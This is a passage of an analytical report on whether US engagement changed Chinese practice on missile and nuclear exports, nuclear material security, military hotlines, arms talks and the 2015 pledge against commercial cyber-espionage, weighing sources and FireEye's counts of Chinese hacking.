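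American pressure clearly had an effect, since China answered each round of sanctions with a promise, but a promise was also enough to get the sanctions lifted. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of WMD and Missiles* says China took "some steps to mollify" foreign concerns while its supplies made proliferation worse. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015) names Pakistan, North Korea and Iran as recipients of Chinese technology.

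A more generous explanation is that Beijing meant its promises but couldn't control its companies. This fits Hecker's description of Chinese export controls in 1994 as weak and opaque. The explanation is less convincing after 2002, when China published its own rules on missile exports. China applied to join the missile regime in 2004, but the members have not let it in. In 2023 and 2024 the State Department was still sanctioning Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. The norm has reached step three, and practice at step four is patchy.

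The contrast between missile and nuclear exports is useful because the same two governments were negotiating about both. Pakistan helps China to balance India, so China had a strategic reason to continue the missile trade. Safety in parallel would predict this difference. But the cases also differ in other ways. Nuclear restraint brought a bigger reward (access to American reactors), and Chinese nuclear scientists had far more contact with American colleagues.

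Nuclear exports had exceptions too. After joining the suppliers' group, China agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, which should not have qualified because it does not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites. China said that an earlier agreement covered the sale. This is close to what the non-comparability view predicts, that the state will set a rule aside when it wants a deal. But one-party states are not the only ones that bend export rules for strategic partners. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to make an exception for India, which also did not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites.

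### Learning to guard nuclear material

A country also has to protect its plutonium and enriched uranium from theft and keep track of how much it has. Contact on these matters was among technicians, and it is easier to see who taught what to whom.

In the nuclear case, the easiest channel of influence to trace is American training in tracking nuclear material. It began on the civilian side in 1984, the year China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scientists from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, near Beijing, took American courses on the subject, and by July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven, both American laboratories. Hecker says these scientists formed the foundation of China's system for accounting for nuclear material, which they applied first at the Qinshan and Daya Bay power plants.

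When Hecker visited the institute in March 1994, he found that safety and security practices were still "lax or non-existent". He had recently been to Russia, where the collapse of the Soviet Union had left nuclear material poorly guarded, and he worried about similar dangers in China's weapons complex.

That July the State Department approved an exchange between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. Hecker and his hosts had hoped to cover basic physics and the safety of the weapons, but Washington limited the exchange to arms control and non-proliferation. A committee from six government departments and agencies oversaw it. According to Prindle, the exchange sent no money to the Chinese side, unlike the much larger programme with Russia.

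The main project was a demonstration of how to guard and count real nuclear material, held in a vault-type room at the civilian institute. The Chinese supplied the building, the material and instruments for measuring it without opening its container. The Americans brought intrusion sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries had worked on the specifications together. Hecker says the demonstration took place over a week in June 1998, before Chinese government and industry officials.

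Demonstrating a method is different from adopting it, and in 1998 the two sides were still only discussing a prototype at a working nuclear site. The Chinese also turned down some American proposals, including a joint study of tremors from mining that would help monitoring stations avoid mistaking them for nuclear tests. The weapons academy said the study was outside its work, and the institute that had run China's tests feared that the data would reveal how powerful those tests had been.

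The fear was reasonable, because American visitors to the Chinese test site had already learned about the geology and depth of its tunnels. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that this later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. China cooperated most readily on dangers to itself. In May 1998, a manager at the academy told the Americans that the academy had to limit its work on nuclear material to protecting China's own.

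### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the committee broadened its inquiry to include spying at the nuclear laboratories. Its report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads, and treated the laboratory exchange as one possible way China had obtained it. The *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos in March 1999, and political controversy followed.

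How much China gained from spying is still uncertain. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, and had probably used it more to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged a separate assessment of contacts between the laboratories, noting that these might have value for safety. *The Cox Committee Report*, by a Stanford group (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), was harsher about the committee. It examined the committee's evidence on Chinese policy, nuclear secrets and missiles, and Hecker quotes its verdict that some "important and relevant facts are wrong".

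*Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* argues that elaborate controls protected American secrets from the start of the exchange. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the allegations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory for most of the period and helped to found the exchange, so he is hardly neutral, but the Jeremiah panel had no such stake and also saw value in the contacts.

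American officials and members of Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut all ties with the laboratories. Hecker tried to revive the exchange from 2004. General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from Washington stating that the past cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both sides. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial".

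The general's insistence was partly personal. Chinese media had spread the story that the country's warheads depended on stolen secrets, and the public believed it. Scientists who had been national heroes found that even friends and relatives seemed to think less of them. In Johnston's theory, concern for standing draws people into cooperation, but here it kept Chinese scientists away because cooperation had cost them their standing at home. Officials in Washington saw the delay differently. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) quotes the security scholar Lora Saalman, who described some American momentum to restart and "longstanding reluctance on the Chinese side".

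### What survived

Work on civilian sites resumed within a few years. The American laboratories gave another demonstration at the same Beijing institute in 2005. Before the 2008 Olympics, they helped improve the physical protection of 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, and it opened in March 2016.

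Hecker offers the Olympics as an example of persuasion. He writes that his Chinese colleagues at first considered nuclear terrorism a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and workshops to convince them otherwise. He also reports, though, that in January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, was already keen to work on terrorist threats to the Games. A government about to host half a million visitors has reason to worry about terrorism without foreign advice. The Americans probably helped more by showing which sources of radiation needed protecting, and how, than by persuading China that the threat was real.

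Civilian nuclear security passes the test of survival fairly well. It outlasted the break after 1999 and kept improving. The training centre also outlasted a second break. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, says that rivalry has "derailed" official engagement, but NTI held unofficial talks with Chinese experts at the centre in July 2026. The practice has reached step four. Self-interest would help explain why it lasted, since China is building about as much reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined, and an accident or theft would threaten that expansion. *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, also credits cooperation, attributing better security in China, Russia and the United States to "independent and cooperative efforts".

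The military sites would make a good comparison, because they belong to the same country and had much less contact with Americans, but outsiders can't see them. Zhang, in *Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*, found that the two countries had not cooperated directly on the security of China's nuclear weapons since the exchange ended. Hecker says at one point that the Americans don't know how much the weapons complex adopted, but at another that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. The second statement is plausible, but the first is easier to defend, because no foreigner has been able to check the guards and accounting systems at a Chinese warhead factory, though they may be excellent.

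### Locks for warheads

China also asked for help with its nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States had shared with the Soviet Union. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused it, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

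*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares American decisions about nuclear safety assistance and explains them largely by the complexity of the technology. Rivals can share a simple device by conveying little more than the idea behind it, but a complicated one depends on know-how that no document fully records. Scientists on both sides have to trust each other enough to explain it, and that trust takes time together to build. American and Russian laboratories had that trust in the 1990s, whereas the exchange with China ended when it had barely started.

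China needed help with warhead safety. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe. The warheads did not appear to have one-point safety, meaning that an accidental detonation of the explosive at any single point will not cause a significant nuclear blast. China also did not seem to use insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. The Chinese side raised weapons safety again that October, but the State Department left it out of the exchange.

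China made some of these improvements anyway. It claims to have demonstrated insensitive explosives in a nuclear device in its last test, on 29 July 1996. Hecker's group also suspected that by 1994 Russia might have helped with the locks. If the Chinese claim is true, a safety practice had moved towards step four without American assistance, because the people responsible for the weapons wanted it. Safety in parallel predicts this when a country has much to gain and little contact. It also predicts clumsy progress, and more than a decade passed between the request to Agnew and that test. The assimilation view cannot explain the change unless the years of scientific visits had taught Chinese designers to want such improvements.

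The same tests that produced safer warheads also produced smaller and lighter ones, which helped China towards missiles that carry several warheads. After testing stopped, the weapons academy rebuilt itself on the American model, with large computer simulations, advanced experimental facilities and its own graduate school. Hecker thinks Chinese scientists were always more interested in how American laboratories worked than in any particular secret. They learned much of the model from published descriptions and from colleagues who had trained in the United States, and most of the rebuilding happened after the exchange ended.

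## Military hotlines and nuclear arms talks

Since 1998 the American and Chinese governments have tried to give their armed forces a way to talk quickly when a collision or a misread manoeuvre could start a fight. They have signed several agreements and set up telephone and video links, but in most crises China has been slow to answer or has refused the call.

American expectations of hotlines came from the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line. They used it dozens of times, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). In 1967 the Americans used it to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow could have taken as hostile. American officials seem to have assumed that China, too, would treat a hotline message as urgent.

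### The agreements and the crises

The first agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, provides for regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air. That April the two governments announced a secure telephone line between their presidents. They had begun talks about it after a 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait.

The presidential line did little to help in 1999, when American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. In 2001 an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, and China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. The maritime agreement could hardly have helped during those hours, because it only arranged meetings and the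 two militaries still had no telephone line of their own.

American defence officials had proposed a defence telephone link with China by the early 2000s, and the two sides agreed to it in February 2008. It was meant to let senior defence officials reach each other quickly in a crisis. In 2007, China had destroyed a satellite in a weapons test, scattering debris in orbit, and had refused to let American warships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm.

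Two non-binding memoranda followed in 2014. Under the first, each side would notify the other of major military activities. The second set rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that meet at close quarters. In 2015 the two sides added video to the telephone link and chose the link as a channel for the notifications.

All of this was in place in 2016, when a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. The Chinese crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the telephone link.

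The link worked in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Two years later Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed. Beijing also suspended the link and cut back other military contacts.

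In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into American airspace, Beijing refused a call from US defence secretary Lloyd Austin. The Chinese defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The Americans had understood that the two sides set up the hotline for this kind of event.

The true record could be somewhat better, because refused calls make the news and successes may stay secret. Still, the agreements are at step two of the five-step scale (signed commitment) and have only occasionally reached step four (actual practice). China's use of them shows no steady improvement over the 25 years after 1998.

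### Contacts since 2023

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen the suspended channel but have rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post. Other contacts resumed slowly. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, held a video call with the head of China's Southern Theater Command. The two sides held the maritime talks in Shanghai the following April.

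In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. The two sides already had such channels on paper. *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025), an article in the American military publication The Watch, repeats Politico's judgment that the previous year's talks had not produced a reliable crisis link at any level.

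The two militaries had much more contact in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, officers held maritime talks in Hawaii. Around the start of September, Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command covers the Taiwan Strait. Later in September, the two governments agreed on the AI incident channel, and China's foreign ministry said they would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and that the two sides held another round of maritime talks later that month.

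These meetings may well be useful, but China has often resumed talks after a crisis, and nothing in 2026 has yet tested whether it would answer calls during one.

### Seat belts for a speeding driver

Many Chinese strategists doubt that hotlines make China safer, and compare them to seat belts for a driver who likes to speed. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to stay away. The strategists worry that American commanders may come closer if they know a phone call can contain the damage from a collision. RAND similarly worried that sharing safety technology with rivals could encourage those rivals to take more risks.

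China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* gathers this reasoning from Chinese scholars and military academics. Hu Bo, who directs a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University, writes that major powers in a crisis want to prevent incidents, but also to limit the adversary with little effort and keep their own forces free to act. Agreeing to a code of conduct for close encounters could also look like accepting that the Americans have a right to be there.

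Wang Xue of Nanjing University says that China refuses calls and delays contact to show resolve and pressure the other side, and that this helps prevent accidental escalation. Wang's reasoning is presumably that an opponent who can't get an explanation will act more carefully. But the opponent might also assume the worst, which hotlines are supposed to prevent.

Even a Chinese officer who wants to answer may not be free to. Freeman and McFarland write that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A lower-level official who spoke to a foreign government without permission could face accusations of foreign influence. The formal procedure is also slow. One side gives notice, the other agrees to talk, and they fix a time and then speak, with a response window of 48 hours. The defence minister, Hegseth's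 counterpart, has little power to decide anything. In 2024, at least, he did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

China Brief concludes that when Beijing doesn't respond, its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. This fits 2020, when they did fear an attack and took the call. It would be dangerous for an American commander to rely on this rule, though, because a call may also go unanswered while a Chinese general waits for permission to take it.

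### What Beijing gets from the links

China keeps negotiating these agreements, so it must see some value in them. Two academics at its National Defense University write that early proposals for such agreements had more to do with self-image and winning over international opinion. That is close to what Johnston calls social influence, and it could explain why China signs hotline agreements more readily than it answers calls. Opening a hotline can also signal warmer relations, as China's naval hotline with Vietnam did in 2024, and reviving talks is a convenient way to repair relations after a quarrel.

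Some Chinese experts want more links with the United States. Hu favours one between regional commanders, and another scholar, Liu Mei, has called for a coast guard hotline in the South China Sea. After the Hawaii talks, the Chinese military said that good communication helps front-line troops act more professionally and avoid misperception, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026). In the same statement, it still objected to American "close-in reconnaissance".

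Hotlines have had their clearest practical benefit on China's disputed border with India, where at least six connected Chinese and Indian units by 2021. Battalion and brigade commanders can call each other immediately, without the 48-hour procedure, and settle a minor clash before it spreads.

### Political system or military weakness?

The wait for clearance, which the non-comparability view predicts, comes from the political system and would remain even if China became the world's strongest military power. But the Indian border shows that quick contact is possible under this system when China's leaders choose to let front-line officers talk to foreigners.

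The Soviet Union had a similar system but still used its hotline. That line originally carried text, which gave leaders time to think. Christian Ruhl, who studies global risks, has suggested a text line for the United States and China, partly because a junior officer could acknowledge a message without committing anyone to a reply. This ought to help if clearance is the main obstacle, but it would help much less if Chinese leaders are deliberately staying silent.

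China's fear of encouraging American patrols depends more on its military weakness. American aircraft patrol near China, which has no comparable presence off California. Hu argues that the Soviet Union could be open with the United States because the two were evenly matched, while China, as the weaker side, cannot. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, ahead of reassuring others.

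Two comparisons weaken this explanation. China is far stronger than the Philippines, yet it has left calls on their hotline unanswered when relations were bad. Moscow still had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States when it agreed to their hotline in 1963, but the two governments had just come close to nuclear war.

A shared fear of accidental war therefore seems to explain China's use of hotlines better than the political system or the balance of power does. China's leaders took the American call when they thought an attack might be coming, and they allow quick calls on a border where soldiers have already fought, but they refused to talk about a balloon that was unlikely to start a war. Safety in parallel predicts this pattern, while the assimilation view wrongly predicts that officers will use the hotlines more as contact grows.

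Engagement contributed to the success in 2020. Freeman and McFarland partly credit Track 2 channels, through which American defence officials learned what was worrying the Chinese. One such forum brings together retired four-star generals and admirals from both countries. These channels had a traceable influence, but they conveyed information at a dangerous moment and did not change how China treats hotlines.

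### Nuclear talks and a growing arsenal

The United States and China held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China suspended them eight months later, in July 2024, to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. As after Pelosi's visit, talks about safety did not survive a dispute over another issue.

The nuclear arms talks probably came too late to affect the size of China's arsenal. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that Beijing decided how large its new force would be during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. On his account, China's leaders have always sized the force against their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and they stopped building once they could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary and worried that American weapons could destroy most of China's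 missiles on the ground and that missile defences could stop the rest.

China had about 290 warheads in 2019. In its December 2025 report, the latest official American estimate, the Pentagon found that the stockpile "remained in the low 600s through 2024" (quoted in Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). The Pentagon also found that production had slowed, but kept its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

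That forecast deserves some caution. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the stockpile at about 620 warheads. Its total exceeds 600 only because it assigns as many as 160 warheads to new missile silos, so the estimate includes many warheads for missiles that China is still fielding. The paper also notes that American intelligence projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon counted only the low 200s in 2020. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). To grow from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 75 a year.

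Beijing says its policy has not changed. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper from the State Council Information Office, repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. It also promises to keep China's forces at "the minimum level required for national security". China has never said how many warheads that is, and a minimum that depends on American defences can rise a long way without any formal change of policy.

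China wants the West to move towards its norm of no first use of nuclear weapons. It sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty in January 1994 and raised the idea again in July 2024. Outsiders can't check a promise about what leaders would do in a war, but they can look for peacetime signs of whether it would be kept. China is thought to store most of its warheads away from its missiles, which fits the promise. The Pentagon says China is also building the ability to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. That could still be consistent with no first use, but it would require keeping some missiles ready with warheads attached.

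The two sides also mean different things by transparency. The white paper treats openness about intentions and policy as what matters most in practice, while American arms control has relied on counting weapons. China's view makes sense for a weaker power, because an enemy that knows where a small force is can destroy it. But it leaves outsiders relying on official statements, the first step on the scale. China has also become less open on one point, as it has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

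China's other main position is that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first and the rest should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* describes this as a long-standing way to avoid substantive talks. It probably is, but China also has far fewer warheads than the United States, which has about 3,700 in its military stockpile, or Russia, which has about 4,400. A treaty that froze all three arsenals today would preserve that difference.

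New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still accepts no limit on the size of its arsenal, and the United States and Russia currently have no limit on theirs either.

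## The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber-espionage

In September 2015 Xi Jinping promised that China would not hack foreign companies to steal trade secrets for Chinese companies. No Chinese leader had accepted such a rule before. Private security companies were already counting break-ins by Chinese hackers, so outsiders could partly check whether China kept the promise.

### Two kinds of spying

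The United States wanted a rule that would forbid spying to help companies compete, but not spying for government purposes. If Chinese hackers read American diplomats' emails, Washington will try to stop them, but it accepts that states do this to each other. If the hackers copy a solar company's production costs and pass them to a Chinese competitor, Washington considers that unacceptable. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018), citing the security scholar Herbert Lin, notes that this distinction exempts a great deal of espionage.

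The distinction between commercial and other espionage suited the United States, which had large intelligence agencies and many companies with valuable secrets. Before September 2015 it had made no progress in persuading allies or adversaries to adopt the distinction, according to CFR's *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*. It did not propose the rule to a United Nations expert group on cyberspace that reported that year. The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017) suggests that the United States expected China and Russia to block it.

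China denied stealing trade secrets rather than defending the practice. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, attributed years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called such accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional". A few months later Edward Snowden leaked documents about American hacking, and a Chinese state newspaper accused the United States of hypocrisy.

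Because of these denials, China could make the later pledge without changing its official position. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) points out that Xi was adding his own authority to his government's long-standing claim that it had never stolen trade secrets.

Many secrets also have both commercial and military value. In August 2014 the United States charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of technology from American military aircraft. Such designs help both air forces and the companies that build their aircraft. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, thinks Chinese leaders may regard this kind of theft as a matter of national security, which the pledge would allow. Neither president said publicly how to distinguish commercial espionage from national security espionage.

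### From indictments to a pledge

In May 2014 an American grand jury indicted five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398. These were the first American criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, one officer took pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China, and another took thousands of files from the solar company SolarWorld, including its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute. The unit also allegedly assigned a third officer to do programming for a Chinese state-owned company, including building a secret database about the iron and steel industries. No trial has tested these allegations.

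In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions against people who stole trade secrets by hacking. By late August the press was reporting that his administration had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, Obama told American business leaders that the measures would show China that this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

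The two presidents announced their agreement on 25 September. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) records that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. They also set up twice-yearly ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a dedicated hotline. Obama renewed the threat of sanctions the same day (Spetalnick and Martina, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, 2015). Days later his intelligence director, James Clapper, told the Senate that he was "somewhat of a sceptic", according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*.

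China made a similar deal with Britain within about a month of the pledge, and in November the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the rule at its summit in Antalya, Turkey. Burke finds the G20 text almost identical to the one from Washington, and doubts that the group would have agreed to it without the Chinese-American deal. China made a parallel commitment to Australia in April 2017, according to CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018). These agreements brought the norm to step two on the five-step scale, a commitment.

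### What FireEye counted

The best public measurement of what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 compromises by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, defining a compromise as a case where a group entered a victim's network remotely. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries and territories.

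FireEye also charted the number of active compromises each month. Some of the chart's figures appear in Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, in Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, and on the legal and security site Lawfare.

| Month | Active compromises | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal |
| April 2014 | more than 70 | Dark Reading |
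| July 2015 | 40 | Dark Reading |
| Autumn 2015 onwards | fewer than 10 | Lawfare |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 | Dark Reading |

These monthly figures would add up to far more than 262, so FireEye must have counted a long break-in in every month it lasted. The number could therefore fall because hackers broke in less often, or because victims found and removed them sooner. Victims can also take months to notice a break-in, so the figures for early 2016 were probably too low.

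FireEye's data came mostly from its customers and from companies that hired it to investigate break-ins, and it concedes that it could see more in some regions than in others. It also had to infer who the hackers were from indirect clues.

A more serious limitation of FireEye's count is that it includes break-ins of every kind, at government bodies as well as companies, while the pledge forbids only theft for commercial advantage. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still got into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files about navigation software at an American technology company. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye says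 it can't definitively classify such cases without knowing who ends up using the data.

Even so, the fall was probably real. FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to report a decline in hacking. John Carlin, who was in charge of national security at the Justice Department, agreed that the attacks had become fewer but more focused. In June 2016, security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

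The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made the pledge, so it is hard to credit the pledge with causing it. FireEye concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" already under way.

### Why the break-ins fell

MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some members of the Obama administration saw the decline as proof that their pressure had worked. In their view, the indictments embarrassed Beijing, and the threat of sanctions then discouraged further theft.

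Xi also had domestic reasons to restrain the hackers. Since 2012 he had been punishing officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes. An army unit that writes software for a steel company is an obvious target for such a campaign, especially if someone in the unit is taking money for it. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and putting their cyber units under tighter central control. That would reduce the number of break-ins even if the leadership still wanted foreign technology, because separate units could no longer choose their own targets.

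The number of detected attacks may instead have fallen because the hackers improved. Dave Aitel, a former National Security Agency official, argued that hackers who can get into any network they choose don't need to break into as many. Segal, who reports Aitel's argument, also warns that attacks may have become harder to detect.

These explanations are compatible, and FireEye's details suggest that different groups changed for different reasons. One group kept targeting chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another seems to have stopped breaking into American organisations but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change. It thinks the 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, so an order from Xi might not have reached them all.

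### The accusations of 2018

During a trade war, American officials began to say that China had broken its promise. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, whose investigation was the legal basis for tariffs, concluded that China was conducting and supporting the hacking of American companies. In November the office said that cyber theft had since "increased in frequency and sophistication", as FreightWaves' *USTR* reports.

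In July 2018 James Lewis, a cyber specialist at a Washington think tank, said of the 2015 agreement, "Most people think it's holding." He also thought the trade war might end it (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*).

The most detailed accusation came that December, when American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking for China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. PBS's *Watch live* (2018) reports that the alleged victims included more than 45 organisations in 12 American states. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the activity "violates the commitment" of 2015. He also said that many of the targeted companies worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had picked for promotion (Justice Department, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*).

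The secretaries of state and homeland security, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), were more careful, saying in *Joint Statement* only that the United States was "concerned" that the hacking broke the pledge. But they also date the hacking to "at least 2014". If that is right, hackers linked to the ministry were active both before and after Xi made his promise, including during the months when FireEye was counting fewer than ten active break-ins.

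China rejected the charges, as it had rejected earlier ones. American officials had an interest in making China look untrustworthy during a trade war. Britain was not in a trade war with China, but its foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, also said that the hacking went against China's promises to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). The case for a breach is therefore fairly strong, though no court has tried the two men.

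More recent official warnings go beyond commercial espionage. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies' annual assessment ranked China as the top military and cyber threat to the United States and cited its ability to compromise American infrastructure, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. The 2015 pledge doesn't forbid such attacks, because breaking into a power grid gives no company a competitive advantage. Complaints about commercial theft continue too. ITIF, a technology think tank that wants tougher trade measures, still lists economic espionage among its grievances in *Comments to USTR Section 301 China's Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025).

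### Applying the four tests

The pledge can't have started the decline in hacking, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The timing of the indictments fits much better, since prosecutors announced them in May 2014. The domestic explanations fit less well. Xi's campaign against corruption was under way by January 2013, when the hackers were still very busy, and the biggest change to the army's cyber forces came on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline.

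But the decline also sped up. Active break-ins took 15 months to drop from over 70 to 40, and then only a few months to drop below 10. Those few months included the threat of sanctions, the preparations for Xi's visit and the pledge itself. FireEye suspects that China may have restrained its hackers before the visit to avoid bad publicity. Timing alone can't show which of these sped up the decline, but the summit may have contributed.

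The influence of engagement on China's stated position is unusually easy to trace. The United States spent years pressing for a distinction between commercial and other espionage that China had not recognised. Xi accepted it in Washington, and nearly the same sentence appeared in the G20 statement two months later. Inside Cybersecurity quotes the State Department crediting "persistent engagement". It is less clear whether engagement affected the hacking itself. Nobody outside China has produced an order to stop, and FireEye's finding that the groups did not change together is some evidence against there having been one.

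The State Department's phrase also omits the threat of sanctions. American officials had been making public demands for about two and a half years before Xi agreed, and Obama was close to imposing penalties when he did. China similarly issued its 1997 nuclear export rules just before Jiang Zemin visited Washington. The threat gave Xi a reason to agree that month, and the talks produced wording he could accept.

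China would probably have reduced careless, freelance hacking even without foreign contact, because Xi wanted control over the hackers. It would have been much less likely to give up stealing useful technology, since its industrial plans depended on catching up with foreign companies.

Segal reports that Chinese hacking of Russia, which had not threatened sanctions, rose, with the security company Kaspersky finding nearly three times as many attacks on Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries in the first seven months of 2016. If Xi's reforms alone explained the fall in hacking of American targets, hacking of Russia should have fallen too. The rise suggests that American pressure also contributed, perhaps by sending hackers elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because the attacks on Russia look more like ordinary military spying, which China had never promised to stop.

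American officials held talks with China's Ministry of Public Security in December 2015 and June 2016, and the two sides had a cybercrime hotline running by August 2016. If the US Trade Representative is right, commercial theft was growing again by 2018, so restraint lasted three years at most, and hackers working for the Ministry of State Security may never have shown any. This counts against the assimilation view, which predicts that hacking would fall and stay low. The safety-in-parallel view fits better, because China had less reason for restraint once tariffs were coming anyway and it could no longer hold off sanctions that way. The hacking that Pompeo and Nielsen describe is closer to what the non-comparability view predicts, which is that China would carry on where outsiders couldn't see.

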